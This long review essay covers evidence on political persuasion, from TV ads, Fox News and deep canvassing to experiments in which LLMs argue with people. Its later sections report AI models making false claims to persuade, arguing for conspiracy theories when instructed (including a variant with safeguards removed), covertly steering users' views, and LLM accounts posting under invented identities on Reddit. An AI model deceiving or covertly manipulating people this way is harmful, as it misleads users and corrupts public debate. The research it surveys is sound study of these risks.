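Television viewers may miss or ignore a party's advertisements, so Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested what happens when people do watch them. They ran 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they showed some members of a survey panel one or two current campaign advertisements and showed others an advertisement for car insurance. About 34,000 people took part in all.

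On average, an advertisement changed people's rating of the candidate it promoted or attacked by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed their voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. People answered right after watching the advertisement, before they could forget it or hear a reply, so the effect on election day would probably have been smaller. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured actual votes after showing digital advertisements more than a million times in randomly chosen areas, and also found only a small effect.

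The small average does not appear to conceal advertisements that worked very well on some people and badly on others. Estimates from single weeks varied widely, but only about as much as chance alone would produce with samples of this size. The most successful advertisement improved ratings by 0.43 points (a figure corrected in a later *Errata* note), while another seemed to backfire by almost half a point. Coppock and colleagues found no clear difference between attacks and promotion, or between Democrats, Republicans and independents.

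Their results only partly fit Kalla and Broockman's theory. The effect on voting intentions seemed to shrink as election day approached, as the theory predicts. But advertisements changed ratings at least as much in the general election as in the primaries, although the theory implies that party labels should make them less effective in the general election.

### When Fox News came to town

A news channel can reach the same viewers for hours every week. Fox News, which is well to the right of the other main American networks, began broadcasting in October 1996. By 2000 it was available in about a fifth of the towns with cable television in the 28 states that DellaVigna and Kaplan studied. Their paper *The Fox News Effect* (2007), which introduced the persuasion rate, compared 9,256 towns with and without the channel. Neighbouring towns often differed in whether they had Fox because their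 cable companies had made different deals. One large company offered it in a third of its towns, and another that had signed a deal later offered it in fewer than a tenth.

Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote grew by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it. The towns with Fox had not been moving towards the Republicans any faster before the channel arrived. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox gained George W. Bush about 200,000 votes nationwide. Bush won the 2000 election by carrying Florida, where his margin was 537 votes.

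The effect on viewers was larger, because most people in these towns did not watch Fox and many who did were already Republicans. The channel persuaded 3 to 8% of its non-Republican viewers, counting anyone who had watched in the past week. The figure rises to 11 to 28% when only those who watched for at least half an hour are counted, because the same votes are then divided among fewer people. Turnout also rose, particularly in Democratic districts, so some of these people were probably conservatives who would otherwise have stayed at home, rather than voters who changed sides.

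An earlier draft of the study found no effect, which is a reason for caution about a difference of half a point. But Fox also raised the Republican vote in Senate races it hardly covered, so it seems to have changed more than viewers' opinion of Bush. The effect was no smaller in 2004, after viewers had had years to notice the channel's slant. If they had fully allowed for it, as Mercier's theory would suggest, the effect should have faded.

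### Deep canvassing

Most canvassers explain why their candidate is better. After California's voters banned same-sex marriage in 2008, the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed a slower method, now called deep canvassing. The canvasser asks what the voter thinks about an issue and why, and listens without approving or objecting. She may then describe how the issue has affected her or someone she knows. Next she asks about the voter's own life, for example whether anyone has ever judged him for being different, and lets him tell the story. She invites him to compare that experience with those of the people they are discussing. Finally she answers his worries and asks whether the conversation has changed his mind.

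In December 2014, Science published a paper by Michael LaCour, a graduate student, and the political scientist Donald Green that seemed to show such visits had remarkable effects. According to *Fake Science, Real Consequences* (Healy, 2015), the trial involved 972 voters and both gay and straight canvassers, and the paper reported strong and persistent changes in opinion about same-sex marriage after visits from the gay canvassers. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tried to do a similar study in Miami, but far fewer people answered their survey than LaCour had claimed for his. When they contacted the firm that had supposedly carried out his survey, it knew nothing about the project.

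Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015) then examined LaCour's data. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* showed that the first round of answers was statistically indistinguishable from an existing national survey, and that later answers differed from the first round by small, perfectly regular random noise. LaCour denied inventing the data but said he had destroyed the originals. *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour* (Bartlett, 2015) reports that he admitted the $793,000 in research grants he had claimed did not exist. Green asked Science to retract the paper, which it did on 28 May 2015.

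The Miami experiment went ahead that June. The county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people, and campaigners feared a backlash. Broockman and Kalla invited about 68,000 registered voters to take an online survey, and 1,825 took it. Canvassers then visited these people and reached 501. PBS's *Face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says* reports that there were 56 canvassers and that the voters were randomly split into two groups. One group had a ten-minute conversation about transgender people and the other had one about recycling.

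In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) found that people whom canvassers had talked to about transgender people felt about 10 points warmer towards them, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a comparison group did. The difference lasted at least three months and was larger than the average change in Americans' feelings towards gay people between 1998 and 2012. Canvassers who were not transgender were as effective as those who were. The conversations also increased support for a law against discrimination towards transgender people. That support fell for a while after the researchers showed people an opponents' advertisement, but the difference between the groups had returned by the last survey.

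This is much better than campaigns usually achieve, and on a subject people feel strongly about. But most of those 68,000 voters never answered the survey, and the ones who did and then opened the door may have been unusually willing to listen. Many had probably thought little about transgender people before, and no party was telling them every day what to think. These conversations also take a trained person's time, which is one reason to compare canvassers with AI systems.

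Later experiments tested which part of the conversation changes attitudes. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman reported three trials in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the first trial, canvassers who gave only arguments had no effect. Those who gave the same arguments but also exchanged stories with voters, without judging them, changed attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. The effect was far smaller than in Miami, but it lasted a long time for a single conversation.

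Their next study suggested that hearing about someone else's experience mattered more than being asked to recall a similar one. Listening may matter less than canvassers believe. Santoro, Broockman and colleagues tested its effect in *Listen for a change?* (2025), using video conversations about unauthorised immigrants with about 1,500 people. A story about an immigrant's life reduced prejudice for at least five weeks. When the speaker also listened attentively, people liked the speaker more but didn't change their views any further. Listening may still help a canvasser keep a stranger at the door long enough to tell the story, but the experiment couldn't test this because its participants had already agreed to talk.

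### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

Broockman and Kalla next studied people who had chosen a partisan source, recruiting about 800 regular Fox News viewers who hardly ever watched CNN, which is to the left of Fox. According to Columbia Journalism Review (2022), these viewers reported watching 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% called themselves Republicans. In September 2020, two months before a presidential election, the researchers offered more than 300 of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and used quizzes to check that they did. This group watched nearly six hours of CNN a week.

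The two channels were covering different news. CNN spent much more time on how severe the Covid-19 pandemic was, while Fox warned more about fraud in postal voting and implied that Joe Biden wanted to cut off money for the police. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that, compared with the other Fox viewers, those paid to watch CNN were:

- 6 points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better
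- 6 points less likely to believe that Biden would end police funding
- 7 points more likely to support postal voting.

They also thought worse of Donald Trump and became more aware of bias at Fox. They did not stop being Republicans.

When the payments ended, most of the Fox viewers went back to Fox. Many of the effects then seem to have faded, although Kalla calls the later data inconclusive. If they did fade, the experiment can't show whether this was because the viewers were watching Fox again or because nobody was reminding them of what they had learned. But the Beijing students whom Chen and Yang paid to read foreign news kept reading it. Perhaps they had found something they could not get elsewhere, whereas the Fox viewers could always have watched CNN and had chosen not to.

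In a similar experiment in Türkiye, Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues had people follow online news from the other political side for seven months (*Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, 2025). The participants consumed more of this news, and their political views became more moderate.

### Exposure, competition and party loyalty

In the middle of an election campaign, some of the Fox viewers accepted what CNN reported on several subjects, rather than dismissing it or becoming more hostile to it. This implies that they had not held these views before partly because they had seldom heard the case for them.

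Broockman and Kalla (2025) argue in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption* that people can get into the habit of watching a partisan channel for reasons unrelated to politics, even when they don't fully share its slant. These viewers may be open to other views but never hear them.

Some evidence also suggests that competing messages weaken persuasion. Fox News swayed fewer votes in towns with more cable channels, and the Ohio canvassers persuaded voters in August but not in October. But towns with more channels also differ in other ways, and voters have firmer opinions by October. None of these studies randomly varied how much competition a message faced.

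One likely reason short advertisements have so little effect is that they tell people very little they haven't heard, whatever their party. Lack of exposure can't fully explain it, because Coppock and colleagues made sure that people watched the advertisements, with at most one competing advertisement in the same session, and the effects were still tiny. Party loyalty can't fully explain it either, because independents were no easier to persuade in those experiments or in Kalla and Broockman's.

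Watching nearly six hours of CNN a week for a month changed what some Republicans believed about the pandemic and postal voting, but not which party they belonged to. The researchers paid each viewer roughly $375 over the month, or more than $5,000 for each additional supporter of postal voting, and many of those supporters may not have kept the opinion for long.

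## Experiments in which AI argues with people

Paying people to watch CNN for a month and sending trained canvassers to their doors are both expensive ways to change opinions. A large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can hold a conversation, can argue with thousands of people at once at little cost. Most experiments on how well LLMs persuade people share a basic design.

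Participants rate how far they agree with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. They then exchange typed messages for several minutes with an LLM instructed to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. A randomly chosen control group talks with an LLM about something neutral, or has no conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, so averages of 60 and 50 give an effect of 10 points. This is not a persuasion rate, because a 10-point effect could mean that everyone moved by 10 points or that one person in ten went from complete disagreement to complete agreement.

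An early success was with believers in conspiracy theories, who have a reputation for ignoring evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an LLM made by OpenAI, then answered that evidence in detail. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and was still that much lower two months later. The typical participant became less sure of the theory but did not abandon it.

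### What makes an LLM persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) applied the design to ordinary politics in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points.

Conversation was more persuasive than a written message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with the LLM GPT-4.5 moved people by 10.5 points, while reading a 200-word message it had written moved them by 6.9. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but a smaller study can easily miss a difference of three or four points.

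The experiments also measured how much various changes to an LLM added to its effect:

| Change | Points added |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's retraining of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive of several replies, in freely available models | 2.3 |
| The same selection, in commercial models | 0.6 |
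| Training freely available models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the LLM information about the person | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers had trained them all to converse in the same way. Size was a poor guide to the persuasiveness of commercial models, because companies also do their own further training, called post-training. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

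The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, their system wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly what the older GPT-4o achieved. So a political group could run a persuasive model without access to one of the largest.

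Tailoring arguments to personal data, a common worry about AI persuasion, made little difference in these experiments. The researchers tried three ways of doing this, using participants' age, party and initial opinions among other things, and none added more than a point. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailoring either. An LLM in conversation already responds to whatever the person says, so these results show only that a file of personal data adds little to that.

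The LLMs were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. Telling them to imitate deep canvassing worked less well than telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Kalla and Broockman found nearly the opposite in door-to-door canvassing, where arguments alone had no effect and personal stories changed attitudes. But the canvassers were trying to reduce prejudice against a group of people, while the LLMs mostly argued about policies that most participants probably knew few facts about. An LLM can also recite dozens of statistics, which a canvasser can't, but it has no life of its own to describe.

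The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when it was told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the instructions, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

### The loss of accuracy

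Many of these claims were false. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, judged 81% of all the claims accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, it judged 62% accurate when the model was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The retraining that made GPT-4o more persuasive also cut its share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points.

The false claims don't seem to be why the LLMs were persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. More likely, a model that must produce many facts in a few minutes produces worse ones. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an LLM that combined every persuasive feature would move opinions by 16 points, or by 26 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

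### Voters in three countries

Opinions about well-known politicians were harder to change, at least in the United States. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes an experiment conducted before the 2024 presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an LLM that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Support for the LLM's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of the gain remained a month later. The LLM had more influence on people who had opposed its candidate, and when it discussed policies rather than personality.

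In the experiments by Coppock and colleagues, a 30-second advertisement moved ratings of a candidate by the equivalent of a little over 1 point on this scale. The LLM had about twice as large an effect, but it took much more of each person's time.

In Massachusetts, an LLM moved opinions on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs by more than 10 points. That fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaigns persuade more easily when voters can't rely on a party label. But LLMs also had large effects before national elections in Canada and Poland, where voters did have party labels. Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* says that roughly one participant in ten in those countries changed their voting intention. The shares were smaller in the United States. Among people who had not planned to vote for Harris, one in 21 switched to her after talking with the LLM that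 supported her, and one in 35 switched to Trump in the equivalent group. Perhaps few Americans had much left to learn about Trump by 2024. All these figures count what people said they would do, and some might have changed their answers without any conversation.

Scientific American reports that Rand, a senior researcher on both the voter study and the 707-issue study, thinks the results contradict the common belief that changing people's minds about politics is extremely hard. According to Nature Asia (2025), the voters knew the LLMs would try to persuade them. The LLMs were instructed to be polite and truthful, but in every country they made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-leaning candidates than when they supported left-leaning ones.

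### AI against debaters and canvassers

A skilled person might have done better than any of these LLMs. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, without being told whether their partner was human. The AI partners were commercial LLMs, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue from facts. Most of the human persuaders could win money, with a top prize of £1,000.

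| Persuader | Selection and preparation | Effect in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically 10,000 conversations in their careers, and a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best online workers | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 in a tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in a major international competition, with about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
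| Elite debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to argue from facts | 13 to 14 |

The debaters included four world champions and had chosen the issues themselves. The AI's average effect was larger than the estimated effect of any of the 275 online workers and debaters. Its lead was greatest among people who had initially disagreed with the proposal, and somewhat larger among those who knew less about the issue.

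### More information in less time

The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second, and it made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation.

The researchers first tried to make the human debaters more persuasive. A coaching tool let 43 of them argue with the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, which could be chance.

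The researchers then slowed the AI down. They delayed its replies by about 92 seconds and tried to hold its messages to an average of 51 words. LLMs follow such limits loosely, so every day the researchers reset the length they asked for:

new target = (E − p × M)/(1 − p)

Here E is the average length of the debaters' messages, p is the share of messages collected so far, and M is the average length of the model's messages so far. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its messages, the new target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6, or 45 words.

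When limited to human speed and length, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation and was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. The estimate rules out a difference of much more than 1.7 points either way. The people it talked with rated its arguments weaker and said they had learned less, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and humans.

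This is good evidence that the AI won by saying more rather than by using a better method of argument. It doesn't explain why saying more works. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a given person, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The experiment also changed speed and length together, so it can't separate their effects.

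The AI may have outperformed the human persuaders partly because the chat program stopped them from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared paragraphs could deliver much more information than the debaters did.

Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Mercier says that people change their minds for good arguments, but a long list of relevant facts looks like a good argument. Listeners can't use the plausibility check he describes to catch an invented statistic if they know no statistics on the subject.

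### The review that found no difference

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven earlier studies with 17,422 participants. On average, LLMs and humans were about equally persuasive. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

The review's result probably differs from that of the contest against the debaters mainly because seven of the review's 12 comparisons used a single written message, usually from a model of the GPT-3 generation. Someone writing 200 words for a stranger to read later can take as long as she likes, and the reader gets about as much text from her as from an LLM. The LLM therefore has no advantage in speed or quantity, much like the AI that the researchers slowed down. The other five comparisons used conversations, but with older models than the ones that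 beat the debaters, because the search for studies ended in May 2025.

The studies' results also differed by more than chance would produce, so the average hides some real differences. Hölbling and colleagues could not show that these differences depended on whether a study used a message or a conversation. Together with the model and the topic, this factor accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. But several factors together can easily fit 12 results closely, so this is only weak evidence that they explain the variation.

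### Giving away a pound

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to give money, since the debating experiments had measured what people said. Participants talked about the charity Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence.

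The choice was real but very easy, because the money came from the study, participants had to decide straight away, and none lost more than a pound. In its earlier work for the charity, AppcoUK had raised £824,297 from 22,583 people, or about £36.50 each. Persuading people to give that much of their own money is a different task, and the canvassers may be better at it when they can speak to people directly. The AI raised the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did, and much of its advantage came from donors giving more.

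When the participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

### Promoting conspiracy theories

If false claims persuade as well as true ones, an LLM should be able to spread conspiracy theories as well as refute them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They randomly assigned each person to an LLM that argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100:

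| LLM | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Neither side had a consistent advantage, except when GPT-4o had to be accurate. There was no control group, because earlier studies had found that people who discuss something unrelated hardly change their beliefs. Any general drift in the answers would have affected both groups alike, so it can't explain why they moved apart by more than 15 points with every model in the table. But a drift of a few points could hide a small advantage for one side.

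People were more likely to make very large changes toward the truth than away from it. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

The standard version of GPT-4o argued for the theories 97% of the time, so OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. Telling it to use only accurate arguments cut its persuasive effect by more than half, and reduced false claims from 23% to 6% of those it made for the theories. In 15% of these conversations it didn't argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it still had about two-thirds of its usual effect, because it could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context.

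In the earlier experiments on politics, an LLM was no more persuasive when it was allowed to invent evidence. The results may differ because there are plenty of true facts on both sides of a dispute about housing or taxes, but few that support the idea that the moon landings were faked.

GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, usually argued against the theories when instructed to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The other three companies' models in the table all argued for the theories when instructed to, even though Costello and colleagues had left the normal safeguards in place.

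The new beliefs were easy to reverse. After the final rating, the researchers told participants that the LLM had misled them, and a second LLM session rebutted its false claims. Belief then fell below its starting point, by 3 points with standard GPT-4o. One participant began 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, rose to 99% after talking with GPT-4o, and fell to 10% after the correction. Someone who can move that far twice in one sitting probably never had a settled belief about it. The correction was also much better than most people would get outside the experiment, since it came immediately, answered the specific claims they had heard, and included an admission that the first conversation was deceptive.

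Participants were more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, they wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory cut the share of people who would post in favour of it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for the theory raised that share by only about 9 points with Claude and Grok, and this increase could be due to chance. The participants never posted anything, but their answers suggest that some people who had become more inclined to believe a theory did not want others to know.

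### Paid attention and no opponent

Everyone in these experiments had signed up for a paid study. In the 707-issue study, people could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee but went on for seven on average, so many seem to have been interested. However, people who join online studies may be unusually willing to read long messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would keep up such demanding conversations outside a survey. Chen and Yang's students in Beijing had free access to foreign news but mostly ignored it until someone paid them to read it.

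The participants also heard only one side, whereas in an election they would hear the other side from rival campaigns, the news and their friends. The closest these studies came to presenting the other side was correcting the conspiracy theories, and the corrections eliminated the LLM's effect. If both sides in a campaign used equally fast LLMs, much of their influence might cancel out.

Most outcomes were opinions that participants gave within minutes of the conversation. Some participants may have been trying to please the researchers, but that can't explain the whole effect, because part of it lasted. In the 707-issue study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months after they had taken part in the contest between AI and humans. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions again, the AI's effect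 had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The AI was still detectably ahead of the humans, but its lead had shrunk from about 5.6 points to 1.5. A second or third conversation might have renewed the effect or added to it, but these experiments did not test that. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Moonies, Mormons and Nazis all recruited largely through people the recruits already knew, and no experiment has yet compared an LLM with a trusted friend.

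## AI persuasion outside the experiment

Participants in the experiments on AI persuasion had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. In ordinary life, people open a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet or plan a holiday, and they can ignore anyone who wants to argue about politics. How many people AI persuades therefore depends on who will listen to it as well as on how well it argues.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

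*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested a persuasive chatbot in people's everyday use. Kalla, who had earlier run the canvassing trials with Broockman, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second and third groups used an unmodified chatbot, and the third group afterwards had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

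The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. If nearly everyone initially disagreed with the chatbot, the persuasion rates are close to those figures.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. How reassuring this is depends on why the covert effect was so small, especially on how many users ever discussed the policy.

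An average effect of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that one user in ten discussed the issue and the covert arguments moved those users by 0.34, almost as much as the open conversation did. It could also mean that every user discussed it and moved by only 0.034, in which case slipping politics into other conversations hardly works.

The way people use chatbots suggests that the subject seldom came up. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues found that nearly 80% of conversations were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing. Some of the requests for information must be about politics, but few can be about any one economic policy. A company or government that controlled a chatbot could have it bring up the policy unprompted or slant its summaries of the news, though users would then be more likely to notice and switch to another chatbot.

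The estimate is also less precise than it looks. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 0.09 standard deviations between two of them, though adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow that range. Without that adjustment, the true covert effect could be anywhere from zero to a third of the open conversation's effect. The open conversation also came last, so its effect was probably fresh when people gave their final answers, while arguments from the first weeks had had time to fade.

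Secrecy itself is unlikely to have weakened the covert chatbot, since telling people that a chatbot meant to persuade them did not make it more persuasive in either of two studies. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that this warning made a chatbot less persuasive in an experiment with 1,500 British participants, on issues where Hackenburg and colleagues had found large effects. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, detected no such loss, and belief still fell by 9 points among people who were warned. Its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate loss, so the two results may not conflict.

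A better explanation is that a chatbot helping with something else has little room to argue. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument was much less effective. One that kept its replies short did about as well as usual, but its conversations still averaged 588 words from the AI and about 18 claims, which is more than a chatbot can fit into a remark while giving tax advice.

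Kalla's result is a good reason not to treat the effects in survey experiments as forecasts. Those experiments measure what happens to people who have the conversation, and a forecast also has to account for how many people would have it. But his experiment doesn't set an upper limit on AI's influence, because voters can start the conversation themselves, for example by asking a chatbot which party has the better tax plan. Also, all three of his groups used a chatbot, so comparing them can't show how an ordinary chatbot affects its users' politics.

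### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich had already tried covert persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. A poster whose view changes, even slightly, awards the commenter a "delta". Over four months from November 2024, the researchers used accounts on the forum to post more than 1,700 comments written by LLMs, without telling anyone. For some comments, another LLM first guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts, so that the reply could take these into account.

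The researchers claimed in their draft paper that the comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments did. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, puts the accounts at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the same forum, the model reached only about the 78th percentile.

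Some of the accounts claimed false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The university's ethics committee had told the researchers that the study was exceptionally challenging and that they should follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, many users were furious and Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers told critics that they had checked every comment for harm and that disclosure would have made the study impossible, but they decided not to publish.

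So the results never went through peer review, and there are other reasons to doubt them. The researchers compared their comments with human users' past results, not with human replies randomly assigned to the same posts. Many human commenters are making a joke or a single objection, and don't much care about winning a delta. Posters had also come to the forum to have their views challenged. A delta can be a courtesy to someone who has made an effort, and the researchers didn't check what posters believed a week later.

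The false identities are another problem, because a supposed victim's testimony may have persuaded posters who would have rejected the same argument from an anonymous stranger. Linch rightly says the lying makes the test more realistic, since people who use AI to manipulate others will lie too, but it doesn't make the comparison with human users fairer.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were better at persuasion than the best humans, we should by now see the effects in elections and on social media. He finds none. His main example is the American midterm elections of November 2026, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. He argues that if the advertisements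 had won voters over late in the campaign, the Republicans should have done better than their polls.

This is weak evidence. Coppock and colleagues had found that political advertisements barely persuade anyone, whoever makes them, and AI-generated ones are still advertisements. AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, had forecast about $10.8 billion in spending for the whole election cycle, so the AI-generated part was probably around 2%. Polls would also have picked up any voters whom the advertisements persuaded before they were polled. A four-point polling error can have many causes and could easily hide a half-point gain.

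Text messages are a closer match for the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns were using LLMs to text voters, with material the campaigns had approved. The systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, and campaigns use them to record what voters care about and sometimes to try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used one although he called himself "personally pretty against AI" and wanted to let residents block new data centres.

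According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. He considers this a failure, but ordinary campaign contact also wins very few votes. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people and 1,700 reply. If the LLM won over one in 21 of them, as the pro-Harris one did in the 2024 experiment, the campaign would gain 81 votes, or one for every 1,235 people targeted. Kalla and Broockman's best guess for ordinary campaign contact was one in 800. The texts would probably do worse than this, since many people who reply are already supporters or send only a line or two. A 1.7% response rate is compatible with the large effects found in experiments, but it means those effects may reach only a small part of the electorate.

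Using AI may also hurt a campaign. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested how people in the United States and Britain judge campaign messages. Most studies ignore this because their participants have to read the messages. People judged messages less favorably when they were meant to persuade, and also when the campaign used AI.

### Attention as the bottleneck

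Tadepalli explains the gap by pointing out that participants in experiments volunteer their attention, trust the AI by default, and probably don't hold their views very strongly. Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies the effects of AI on society, similarly thinks that being persuasive is the easy part, getting someone's attention is hard, and changing an established view is harder still (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, 2026). David Rand, who ran several of the experiments, also accepts that people must engage with a chatbot before it can persuade them, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

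Simon's argument about attention is better supported than the one about established views. Opinions of Donald Trump were hard for the LLMs to change, but the AI's advantage over debaters and canvassers was largest among people who initially disagreed with it.

Having to pay to reach people also cancels much of AI's price advantage. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, with this expense included, a campaign would spend $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with an LLM and $100 with traditional methods. Their paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025), found that a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four newer models with campaign advertisements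 and found the models more persuasive, so the cost per voter may since have fallen, although better arguments don't make people more likely to open the message.

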